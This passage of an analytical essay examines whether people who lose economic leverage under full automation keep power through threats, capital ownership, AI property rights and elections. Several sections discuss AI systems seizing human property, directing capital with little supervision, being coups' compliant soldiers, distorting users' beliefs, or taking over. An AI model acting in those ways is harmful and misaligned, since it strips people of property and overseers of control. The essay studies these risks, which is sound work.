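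Demands about laws are harder to meet than demands for money because they can conflict. One person might threaten an attack unless the government raised a tax, and another might threaten one unless it abolished the same tax. An election combines millions of conflicting preferences into a decision, which millions of separate threats cannot do. Nuclear deterrence is a poor model for threats from millions of people, because only a few states have nuclear weapons and each generally knows who would retaliate.

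Widespread destructive power would also endanger everyone. If N people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a probability ε of doing so in a given year, whether through malice, illness or error, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If each of 10 million such people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year, the total risk would be about 1% per year and about 63% over a century. If each person's annual chance were one in ten million, the total risk would be about 63% in the first year.

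In a safer system, each person would have very little power to do harm, and people could coerce others only by acting together in large numbers, as in a general strike. Trammell and Patel seem to want something like this, since they hope for power that is "not enough to bring the world to its knees". Kill switches on productive machines are one attempt to design such a system.

Governments would try to limit their citizens' ability to destroy things. If any citizen could make a deadly virus, the government would have a strong reason to watch everybody, and most people would probably want it to. Officials in China responded to much milder threats by buying more surveillance technology. Violence also has a poor record of winning concessions. Stephan and Chenoweth cite the political scientist Max Abrahms's finding that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time. Attacks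 tend to alienate the public and make members of the security forces less likely to change sides.

Nonviolent resistance has worked better than violence, but automation might end that advantage. Nonviolent resistance works partly by persuading people inside the regime to stop cooperating, and a fully automated regime would have few such people. Citizens might then have only violence, which has usually failed, to use against a government with much better defences than past governments had.

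Mowshowitz reports Kulveit's prediction that threats will stop working. A fall in humans' *share* of useful capacity for violence is not enough to support this prediction, because a saboteur can do as much damage to a power line whether the state has a hundred drones or a million. Whether a threat works depends on how much the damage would hurt the rulers and how quickly they could repair it.

Fast growth supports Kulveit's conclusion. In an economy growing by 3% a year, replacing a tenth of all capital would take about three and a half years. If capital doubled every year, it would take eight weeks. Rulers might still fear for their own lives, but they could protect themselves with filtered air, vaccines and guards that do not catch diseases. Cyberattacks are a more serious danger to a state that runs on machines. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, but the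 owners of most of the computers would start with far more resources than ordinary citizens.

Trammell and Patel are right that people do not automatically become harmless when they lose economic importance. But any threat they still pose is more likely to win them an income than a say over the machines.

### Military AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as human soldiers can, so that it would not fire on peaceful protesters or help a defeated president stay in office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems assisting with coups, and audits to check those systems for secret loyalties.

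Some soldiers may reject an order that others obey, whereas copies of the same AI model would probably all respond alike. If that model had a 95% chance of going along with a coup, a plot that relied on 100,000 copies of it would also have about a 95% chance of securing their cooperation. A plot that needed 100 people, each with an independent 95% chance of going along, would have only a 0.6% chance. A well-designed model could be a more reliable safeguard than any human army, but one hidden flaw could remove the safeguard everywhere at once. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove it.

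Dividing authority would reduce this risk. Different developers could supply different parts of the armed forces, and the law could require several institutions to approve major orders and software changes. Suppose three independent systems must all approve an order, and each has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful one. The chance that all three approve it is 0.1%. But if each also has a 5% chance of rejecting a lawful order, together they will block about 14% of lawful orders. A government at war, or one that feared a rival without such checks, would be tempted to remove them.

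The company that supplies the AI might also refuse to cooperate. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal resembles a soldier's, but it constrains a government only if the government cannot buy a similar system from a competitor, build its own or force the company to comply. Companies answer to their owners, not to voters, so citizens would also need protection from any supplier that could switch off their country's army.

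An army that always obeys the law protects people only as well as the law does. Someone has to decide what the law requires when two candidates claim to have won an election, or when a president declares an emergency. A legislature can also take away rights legally. An army bound by the law would have refused to help Louis Napoleon seize power in France in 1851, but it would have enforced the voting restrictions that the legislature had passed the year before.

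## Whether owning capital protects people who cannot work

People who could no longer earn wages or threaten anyone might still be safe if they owned capital. They would receive its income, and in principle they could refuse to let others use it. The pessimists reply that ownership depends on power these people would have lost.

### What an owner holds

A share in a company gives its owner a claim to part of the profits and a vote on who runs the firm. Together, shareholders can also stop others from using the firm's buildings and machines. Shareholders rely on other people to enforce all of these rights. Directors decide whether to pay a dividend, a registrar records who owns what, courts order defeated directors to leave, and the police remove trespassers.

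Owning capital gives shareholders leverage over people whom the state is willing to restrain, but very little over the state itself. Workers can withhold their labour by staying at home, whereas shareholders who want to withhold a factory need someone to stop others from using it. Many savers have even less direct control, because a fund manager holds the shares and votes for them.

### Why capital could matter more

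Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that capital will matter more once labour matters less. At present, talent is hard to buy because the most able people are rare, hard for outsiders to identify, and often more attached to their own projects than to a salary. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it.

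AI systems as good as the best engineers would remove these obstacles, because anyone could run as many copies as they could afford computers for. Investors who could start hundreds of companies run by AI would not need to find a gifted founder. People without capital would lose most of the ways they can now become rich or influential. Laine expects those who own a lot at the start to keep their advantage permanently.

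Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar argument, in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return. Shares in AI companies might rise sharply just beforehand, but after that the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed. Small investors would keep the same small share of a vastly larger economy. Anyone who owned something would benefit, but the argument holds only if small investors have access to the same assets as large ones and save the same share of their income.

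### How owners could lose their share

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) expects human owners of capital to lose their economic position even if everyone obeys the law. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become minor figures, in many countries without violence, although they had seemed well placed to profit from the huge investments that factories and railways needed.

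One difficulty is owning the right assets. Most of the new wealth came from new firms in new industries, and an investor who held a share of every existing business would have missed much of it. Index funds have the same problem today, because they do not track the whole economy and start-ups are especially hard to include. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against an AI boom that leaves them behind. The insurance is only partial because they cannot buy some of the equity in AI firms.

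Owners also have to charge enough for the use of their capital. Landlords knew roughly what a field could yield, so they could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus as rent. They knew much less about what a factory could earn on the same land. Suppose a site is worth $5 million a year to an AI-run firm, but the landowner thinks it is worth $3 million and charges that much. The firm keeps the other $2 million each year and can invest it in its own capital.

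Millidge argues that even small losses of this kind add up. If newcomers gain a fraction ℓ of the incumbents' share every time the economy doubles, then after *n* doublings:

incumbents' share of all capital = (1 − ℓ)^n

The table assumes that the incumbents start with everything.

| Share lost at each doubling | Incumbents' share after 20 doublings | Their wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
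| 1% | 82% | about 860,000 times as much |
| 10% | 12% | about 130,000 times as much |
| 50% | 0.0001% | unchanged |

With a 10% loss, the original owners become extremely rich but lose most of their share of the economy. Millidge thinks something like this is plausible for humanity. He also guesses that incumbents today keep less than half of new value, but he gives no data for this, and the outcome depends heavily on how much they keep.

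The aristocrats lost their position to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AI systems came to own what human owners lost, and *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that cannot own assets. While that remains true, the value goes to founders, executives and early investors, so some human owners lose to others but the human share does not fall. Millidge's own remedy is similar in that he wants to prevent AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently.

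But a ban on AI ownership might not be enough, because an AI system could direct the capital of a trust or company it managed with little supervision, without owning any of it.

### Small owners, large owners and managers

Shareholders already struggle to control managers, who know far more about the business and can give it their full attention. Millidge thinks investors can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would be even harder to supervise if they thought faster than people and understood things their shareholders could not. Humans might then legally own the economy long after they had stopped making its important decisions.

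This problem is worse for small owners. Suppose better supervision would raise the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%. Someone with $10,000 of shares would gain $100, which would hardly justify an afternoon's work. Someone with a tenth of the company would gain $1 billion and could pay for excellent AI auditors. Small owners could pool their money to hire auditors too, but they would then have to supervise whoever ran the pool.

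Small shareholders can benefit when a large shareholder supervises the company, but he may also cheat them. Suppose he owns 30% of a company and all of its supplier. If the company overpays the supplier by $1 billion, he loses $300 million through his shares and gains $1 billion through the supplier. Courts now limit such deals. If the largest owners came to control the courts, small owners could lose much of their wealth even if no AI system owned anything and no official abolished private property.

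Outright confiscation would be less tempting. The poorer half of Americans own about 1% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, so taking all of them would make the other shareholders only about 1% richer. But holdings that small are also too small to give their owners control over companies. A family's land might be more at risk than its shares if someone wanted the site for a data centre.

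### Whether AI systems would respect human property

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems might leave human property alone because they would want their own to be safe. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, refuse work and own assets. They would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed.

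Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. They could amend the constitution to make this legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing.

Assadi's historical example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and requisitioned grain. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks were also taking from the people who grew the food and ran the industries, whereas under full automation humans would do neither.

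Filan objected that AI systems could draw a clear line between those who still did useful work and those who did not. Assadi replied that every AI system would expect to become obsolete eventually, and so would not want a rule that let others take property from the useless. Even a system that was sure it would stay useful might fear that weaker ones would strike or demand higher pay. This part of his argument applies even if humans do no work. But Filan pointed out that the strongest AI systems might gain by seizing the weaker ones' computers to run more copies of themselves, and that obsolete systems might be easier to upgrade than people.

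He also worried about a chain reaction, in which one seizure made others more likely. If each of 200 independent AI systems had a 0.5% chance of trying to seize human property, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would try. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought the others might stop it to protect the system as a whole.

Mowshowitz expects AI systems to take human property while continuing to respect each other's, as powerful groups have often done to weaker ones. One example is the removal of the Cherokee from Georgia. They had taken up settled farming, written a constitution and signed treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and thousands died after the US Army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave in 1838.

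Assadi argues that seizing Cherokee land was irrational, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises and made the wars against them more costly. He blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off the land. Even if he is right about the costs, they did not prevent the seizure. White Americans also kept buying and improving land, because they did not think theirs would be seized next. The division between humans and machines could be at least as clear as the racial one was in Georgia.

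Conquerors have sometimes let local rulers keep property or status. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He says keeping an accepted ruling family made the Aztec country easier to govern. Fully automated governments would have no similar use for human intermediaries.

Assadi's argument also requires that no single AI system quickly becomes able to do without all the others. He puts the chance that better software alone causes an explosion in AI capabilities at 5–10%. He would put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at about the same level if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. These are personal judgements rather than results from a model.

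Human property could also survive simply because AI systems follow the specifications their developers write. *on owning galaxies* dismisses the idea that today's shares will one day buy galaxies as a failure of imagination, but a reply to that post defends it as one possible scenario for this reason. Human owners would then depend on the people who wrote those specifications and could change them.

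### Giving AI systems a stake in existing law

In the first post of the *Classical Liberal AGI* series, Patel argues that shares and state payments will have value only if AI systems have good reasons to work within existing law. He thinks a deal that serves both sides is safer than hoping every future AI system will love humanity. He says Peru, similarly, would not base its China policy on making every Chinese leader love it.

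People will have a lot to offer at first because they own the computers, factories and power contracts, and can do physical work that will be difficult for early AGI systems. An AI system that leased a car factory would grow faster than one that tried to build its own civilisation in the desert. Patel expects systems that cooperate with humans to out-compete those that don't, as long as the rules are not too burdensome.

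This advantage would shrink as growth sped up. Suppose a group of AI systems controlled 1% of all capital and had to build everything else it needed. Its capital would take about 155 years to match what humans had owned at the start if it grew by 3% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year. Patel's proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to manage the transition than as lasting protection. A critical commenter on his post adds that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely kept political power, and cites the European aristocracy.

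In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related proposal to give AI systems legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that humans and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. These rights would let the two sides build trust through many small trades.

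Assadi points out that this assumes AI systems still want to buy human labour. In a LessWrong discussion of the article, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Full automation would remove much of the reason for the trades that are supposed to keep the peace.

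### Whether a powerful ruler would hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that even an AI system with no concern for people might not take everything they own. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which humans own and produce. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If humans can punish theft severely enough, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence will buy the zinc.

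Thompson then removes the threat of punishment. If several superintelligences rule different areas, people can move away from one that takes too much. If there is only one, it still has a reason to leave people enough to keep them working. In both cases, it takes a moderate amount each year instead of seizing everything if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the ruler gains in the first year by taking everything, s is what it gets in each later year after that, and T is what it gets each year if it takes a moderate amount instead. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the ruler's patience. A ruler with a δ of 0.9 values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year.

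If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, any ruler with a δ of at least 0.67 will choose not to steal. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it could last indefinitely. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend for safety, could make powerful ones more likely to steal.

This protection disappears if the machines can run without their owners. An automated factory produces just as much after the ruler seizes it, so the ruler can take all its output every year instead of part of it. Then s is at least as large as T, and no value of δ below 1 satisfies the condition. The ruler would also lose nothing if the owners moved away, unless they could take the machines with them. The option to leave might therefore protect someone who owned ships better than someone who owned a house.

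In Thompson's final case, a superintelligence has only one chance to take from people. They produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and offer to produce more if it pays in advance. It agrees if:

β ≥ I/E

Here β measures its patience over the time between payment and delivery, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and E is what it gets from the trade. If machines can make the same goods more cheaply, it gains no more from the trade than from ignoring people, so I/E is at least 1. Because β is below 1, and therefore below I/E, it will not pay.

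Thompson assumes that human output stays valuable because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at everything and still leave simple work to them while it does something more important. But people need land and energy to live. If someone's work were worth $1 a day and machines could earn $5 a day with the resources that kept that person alive, a ruler who cared only about wealth would gain by taking those resources.

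Thompson also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that wants nothing humans have but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. It is unclear what they could pay with, since it does not want their resources.

That leaves the threat of punishment, which does not require people to produce anything. Under full automation, human owners would therefore depend mainly on their power to coerce, which they may also be losing. The same reasoning applies if the ruler is a person with an automated army.

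### If AI systems owned capital too

Giving AI systems property could make them more willing to respect human property, but it would also let them accumulate more of their own. Mowshowitz thinks they would end up with all the capital even if nobody took anything from humans. Assadi accepts that they will own most of it because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn.

AI systems could come to own more capital than people without earning higher returns, if they saved more of their income. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital, everyone earns a 10% annual return, and people spend a fifth of their income while AI systems reinvest everything. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 250 years. If everyone earned 30% instead, it would take about a century. Both estimates leave out wages, which would shorten these times.

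The effect on people who cannot work also depends on which rights AI systems receive. Under Assadi's proposal, people would no longer own the AI systems themselves, but they could still own land, data centres and other companies. If hardware became the scarce input, as in the model described earlier, human owners of chips might still receive most of the income. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving each AI system permanent ownership of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems with a secure existence would have less reason to risk a violent takeover, and that many separate systems would restrain one another. But human owners would have to give up some of the hardware that might otherwise support them.

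People would also lose control of companies while they still had a claim to much of the income. Once AI systems held 51% of a company's voting shares, they could choose its directors, even though human shareholders were still entitled to 49% of any dividends those directors decided to pay.

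## How elections and government change as the human role shrinks

Even if elections continue, voters could end up in much the same position as those shareholders, with a legal right that no longer affects any decisions. Owners of capital might get the policies they want whichever party wins, or governments might hand so much of their work to AI systems that elected politicians stop directing it.

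### Why voters do not always tax the rich

In theory, extreme inequality should lead a democracy to redistribute heavily. The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published the best-known version of this argument in 1981. In their model, the government taxes everyone's income at the same rate and divides the revenue equally, so people with below-average incomes get back more than they pay. A few very high incomes pull the average above the income of the median voter, the person in the middle of the income ranking. She therefore votes for a tax, but not a 100% tax, because high taxes lead people to work less.

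Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, give a formula for the rate she chooses. If the payments themselves do not affect how much people work, it becomes:

t = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + mη)

Here t is the tax rate, m is the average income divided by the median voter's income, and η measures how much taxable income shrinks as the tax rises. With η at 0.5, the median voter wants a tax of 32% if the average income is 1.3 times hers, 50% if it is twice hers and 64% if it is ten times hers. She never wants more than 67%, because a higher rate would raise less revenue.

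Full automation with concentrated ownership would make m very large. Under the model, voters would then choose a tax rate close to the one that raises the most revenue. Mowshowitz likewise expects massive redistribution if democratic control survives.

Real voters often do not behave this way. The United States has more unequal incomes than the Scandinavian countries but a smaller government. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little support for the prediction in data from American states between 1979 and 1991. Several comparisons between countries have found no link, or a negative one, between inequality and the size of government.

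Luo and colleagues think the source of the inequality matters. In their version of the model, the government can tax pay but not income from capital. When the richest people receive more from capital, they work less, so average taxable income falls towards the median and the median voter gains less from taxing pay. In data from 15 rich countries between 1960 and 2007, they found that a one-standard-deviation rise in capital income inequality was associated with a fall in government spending of about 2.6% of GDP. Once they accounted for capital income inequality, more unequal pay was associated with bigger government, as Meltzer and Richard had predicted.

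Their measure of capital inequality is rough, because it is the top 1%'s share of all income, which includes executives' pay. Governments also tax capital to some extent. But the result exposes a weakness in the optimistic prediction. If nearly all income came from capital and owners could shield it from tax, voters would collect very little whatever tax rate they chose. Luo and colleagues leave open why voters accept light taxes on capital, though they suggest that people may fear driving it abroad. Another possibility is that owners have more political influence than voters.

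### Whose opinions shape policy

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Their data, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, cover 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

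Gilens and Page found that the opinions of middle-income people seemed to predict policy quite well when considered alone. That link almost disappeared once they accounted for the opinions of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical test Gilens and Page used tends to underestimate middle-income people's influence by a wide margin. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%. Gilens and Page reply that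 people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence of their own.

The study is good evidence that American policy follows affluent opinion, but weak evidence that other people's opinions have no influence. The affluent people in the study, at the 90th percentile of income, are well-paid professionals, not billionaires. Later studies found that policy also favours the better-off in Germany and the Netherlands, where private money matters much less in campaigns, so donations cannot be the whole explanation. Other possible reasons include that poorer people vote less often and that few legislators come from poor families.

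Donations seem to buy access. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend if the request described the supporters as donors. It is harder to show that donations change how legislators vote. In about 40 studies reviewed by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003), most estimates showed no significant effect.

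The 90% agreement between the middle and the affluent gives little reason to expect similar agreement in an automated economy, because most of today's affluent people work for a living. If a small group owned nearly all the capital and everyone else depended on taxing it, the two groups would disagree about the most important policy, which is how to tax capital.

### What AI companies spend on politics

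Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the American midterm elections. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules on political money. Much of the total went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

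AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They belong mainly to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

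Neither network gained much from its spending. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

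The networks seem to have expected some of this. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress.

Political donors' advertised win rates are a poor guide to their influence. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

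Lobbying attracts less attention than elections and continues after them. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million. Voters who win a dispute over data centres, which they can see from their homes, might still lose one over less visible issues such as depreciation rules.

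These sums are tiny compared with the wealth behind them. The $180 million is about 0.01% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. One per cent of that value would be $17.5 billion, more than all sides spent on the 2024 federal elections. AI companies and their investors also spent much of their political money in 2026 opposing each other, but they would have more reason to unite against a heavy tax on capital. The midterms are good evidence that money cannot yet override an angry electorate, but they were an easier test for voters than full automation would be.

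### How the work of government could pass to AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about who does the government's work. They distinguish two kinds of control people have over systems such as economies and states. Explicit control consists of deliberate choices, such as voting, boycotting a company or buying one product instead of another. Implicit control comes from these systems' need for human labor and thinking. A government that mistreats everyone soon runs short of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, even if nobody votes against it.

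They argue that people underestimate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a state without it. Elections set a general direction, while millions of people decide every day what to enforce, what to ignore and when to object. AI could replace these people in several parts of government.

AI companies would replace workers as the main source of tax revenue, much as oil does in rentier states, and machines would replace many soldiers and police.

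Law would change more slowly. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to help write laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases. Statutes could then become so long and complex that people would need AI to understand their rights. Legislators would have the same problem. They might ask AI systems to explain existing law, recommend new laws and draft the bills they vote on.

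Government administration would shift to AI as well, because AI systems can process applications day and night at low cost, and governments that refuse to use them may fall behind foreign rivals. AI officials also appeal to rulers because, if they stay under control, they do not take bribes, build up their own followings or resist orders on principle.

As the number of decisions grows, human reviewers can check a smaller share of them. An agency with 50 reviewers, each spending 20 minutes on a case, can check about 240,000 cases a year. That is 2.4% of 10 million decisions, or 0.24% of 100 million. The agency could use AI to review the rest, but then the people in charge would have to trust the reviewing system too.

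Each minister or manager can make a sensible decision to save money or time, and the government may work better for years. Crime and petty corruption might fall. The main thing citizens would lose is the ability to make the government change direction.

### How losses spread from one system to another

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one system could be used to repair another, for example that the state could correct an economy that no longer pays wages. One system can influence another for the worse as easily as for the better, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would similarly have money to persuade politicians and the public to allow it. The same incentives to adopt AI also affect business, government and culture at once, so all three may weaken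 together.

Redistribution through the state has another problem, called "shifting the burden". Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. If the government treats the household so badly that it stops working or leaves, the government loses $15,000 a year. After full automation, the same household might earn nothing and receive $60,000 a year from the state. The government would then save $60,000 a year by cutting it off. The payment replaces the household's lost income but gives the government power over the household, whose security now depends on the government continuing to answer to voters.

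The same difficulty affects other remedies. A state that regulated AI-made media to protect people from manipulation would gain power over what they see and hear, including criticism of the state. Giving voters more direct power over laws would help less if AI systems had already shaped what voters wanted.

### Where the process could end

People who lost their influence might stay well off at first, which is relative disempowerment. They could later become unable to afford basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment, without any further political change. For example, AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy, and they would no longer have the power to stop it.

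Political control could end up in several places. One way to tell them apart is to imagine voters electing a government that promised a heavy tax on capital.

| End state | What happens after the election | Who can still change the country's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Working democracy | The new government collects the tax | Voters |
| Elections without effect | The new government takes office, but policy barely changes | Nobody reliably, though voters might regain control |
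| Rule by a few owners or officials | The ruling group decides whether to allow the tax | The ruling group |
| Control by AI systems | AI systems decide whether to carry out the tax | No group of people |

A democracy can use a great deal of AI and still work, as long as elected officials can understand the main choices, overrule the systems and replace them without halting the government. If switching off one company's AI would stop pension payments and tax collection, an elected government might have to accept that company's terms.

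Elections can stop affecting policy because donors buy it or because officials delegate it to AI, and these problems need different solutions. Limiting political donations would do little to help legislators who couldn't understand their own laws, and training more officials wouldn't do much to stop legislators from obeying their donors.

Rule by a few differs from control by AI systems because some people can still give orders that the systems follow, but this difference may not last. A small ruling group would have to run a country with very few human helpers, so it would depend on AI advice even more than a large government does. Its members might eventually lose control the same way voters had.

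### Objections to the gradual disempowerment argument

When the paper appeared, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this kind of failure is implausible if developers can cheaply make AI systems follow their users' intentions. Each person could then have an excellent AI adviser that would warn them if they were losing influence and suggest what to do. He was more worried that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power.

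Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since their proposals include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. A good delegate could read a 10,000-page bill and explain which clause would hurt its client. Delegates would help most while citizens' votes still counted, and much less afterwards, because good advice does not give people bargaining power. The government and the largest companies would also have AI advisers and could afford to run many more of them.

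Relying on advice might itself be a problem. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser whose influence grows as people use it, and shows that greater reliance can reduce what people are able to secure by their own choices. The model leaves out the possibility of people using advice to make better plans of their own, which is what the optimists expect.

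*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, offers some early evidence from real users. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the problem became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly. Because the study looked at individuals, it provides very little evidence about governments.

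Another objection is that voters would notice what was happening and stop it. The 2026 midterms support this, since people reacted against data centres while most of them still had jobs, and well-funded groups could not change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that noticing is not enough if each country fears falling behind the others. The more burdensome a restriction is, the stronger the incentive to get around it, so they expect such limits to delay the change at best. Data centres are also unusually easy to notice, and a less visible change, such as a ministry starting to let software draft its regulations, does not prompt a ballot measure.

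Another fair criticism is that the paper describes mechanisms without estimating their strength or speed. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to fill this gap with a simulation. In Sahoo's account, governments respond to whichever crisis attracts the most attention and neglect long-term planning. They come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI, and officials then lose the skills they would need to challenge it. Voting continues throughout, but in the simulation the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions.

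These dates deserve little weight. No government has been through the process, so the speeds in the model are assumptions. The outcome also depends on how easily institutions can rebuild lost skills. If a ministry loses 5% of its remaining expertise each year and never replaces any, half is gone in about 14 years. If it also restores 5% of what is missing each year, its expertise never falls below half. If it restores 15%, expertise levels off at 75%. Sahoo's bleaker result rests on the argument that below some threshold, rebuilding costs more than governments will pay, which may be true but needs evidence.

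Sahoo's remedies follow from the same reasoning. They include protected budgets for long-term planning and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions, even if AI could make them faster. Similarly, pilots sometimes land without the autopilot, which is slightly less efficient but maintains their skill.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of new laws, and the use of AI in courts and security forces. None of these measures would prove that voters had lost control, because a government can use AI heavily and still obey its voters. Repeating Gilens and Page's comparison every few years would be a more direct test. If elections were losing their effect, changes in public opinion should predict changes in policy less well over time, even on questions where ordinary people and the rich disagreed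 strongly.

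## Whether votes and transfers can last without leverage

Even a healthy democracy depends on powerful people accepting election results and paying the taxes that voters choose. The pessimists' last premise is that powerful people will stop doing so once ordinary people can no longer harm their interests. In Ova's model, for example, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent a revolt, so it would redistribute nothing if there were no threat of one.

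Yet rich countries already support many people who could neither revolt nor hold a damaging strike. Trammell and Ho suggest a reason this support could continue.

### How taxpayers can keep one another paying

Trammell and Ho argue that when one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that forces him to pay. In this account, the rich keep paying because the same system would punish them if they stopped, not out of kindness or fear of the people who receive the transfers.

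An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose a hundred owners hold all the capital in an automated economy. Each has an income of 100 a year, of which 20 depends on the other owners honouring contracts with him and recognising his property. Each pays 5 a year to support the people who own no capital. If an owner stops paying, the others shut him out permanently and his income falls to 80. Shutting him out costs each of them 2 a year in lost trade, but they treat anyone who keeps dealing with him as another cheat.

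| What an owner does | Income this year | Income in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Pays, when nobody is cheating | 95 | 95 |
| Stops paying | 100 | 80 |
| Pays and helps to punish a cheat | 93 | 93 |
| Stops paying and refuses to punish a cheat | 100 | 80 |

As before, δ is the value an owner puts on next year's income relative to this year's. He prefers paying to cheating if:

95 ≥ 100(1 − δ) + 80δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.25

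An owner prefers helping to punish a cheat if 93 is at least as large as the same right-hand side, which requires a δ of at least 0.35. Almost everyone is more patient than that, so no owner gains by being the only one to defect, even if the recipients have no votes, strikes or weapons.

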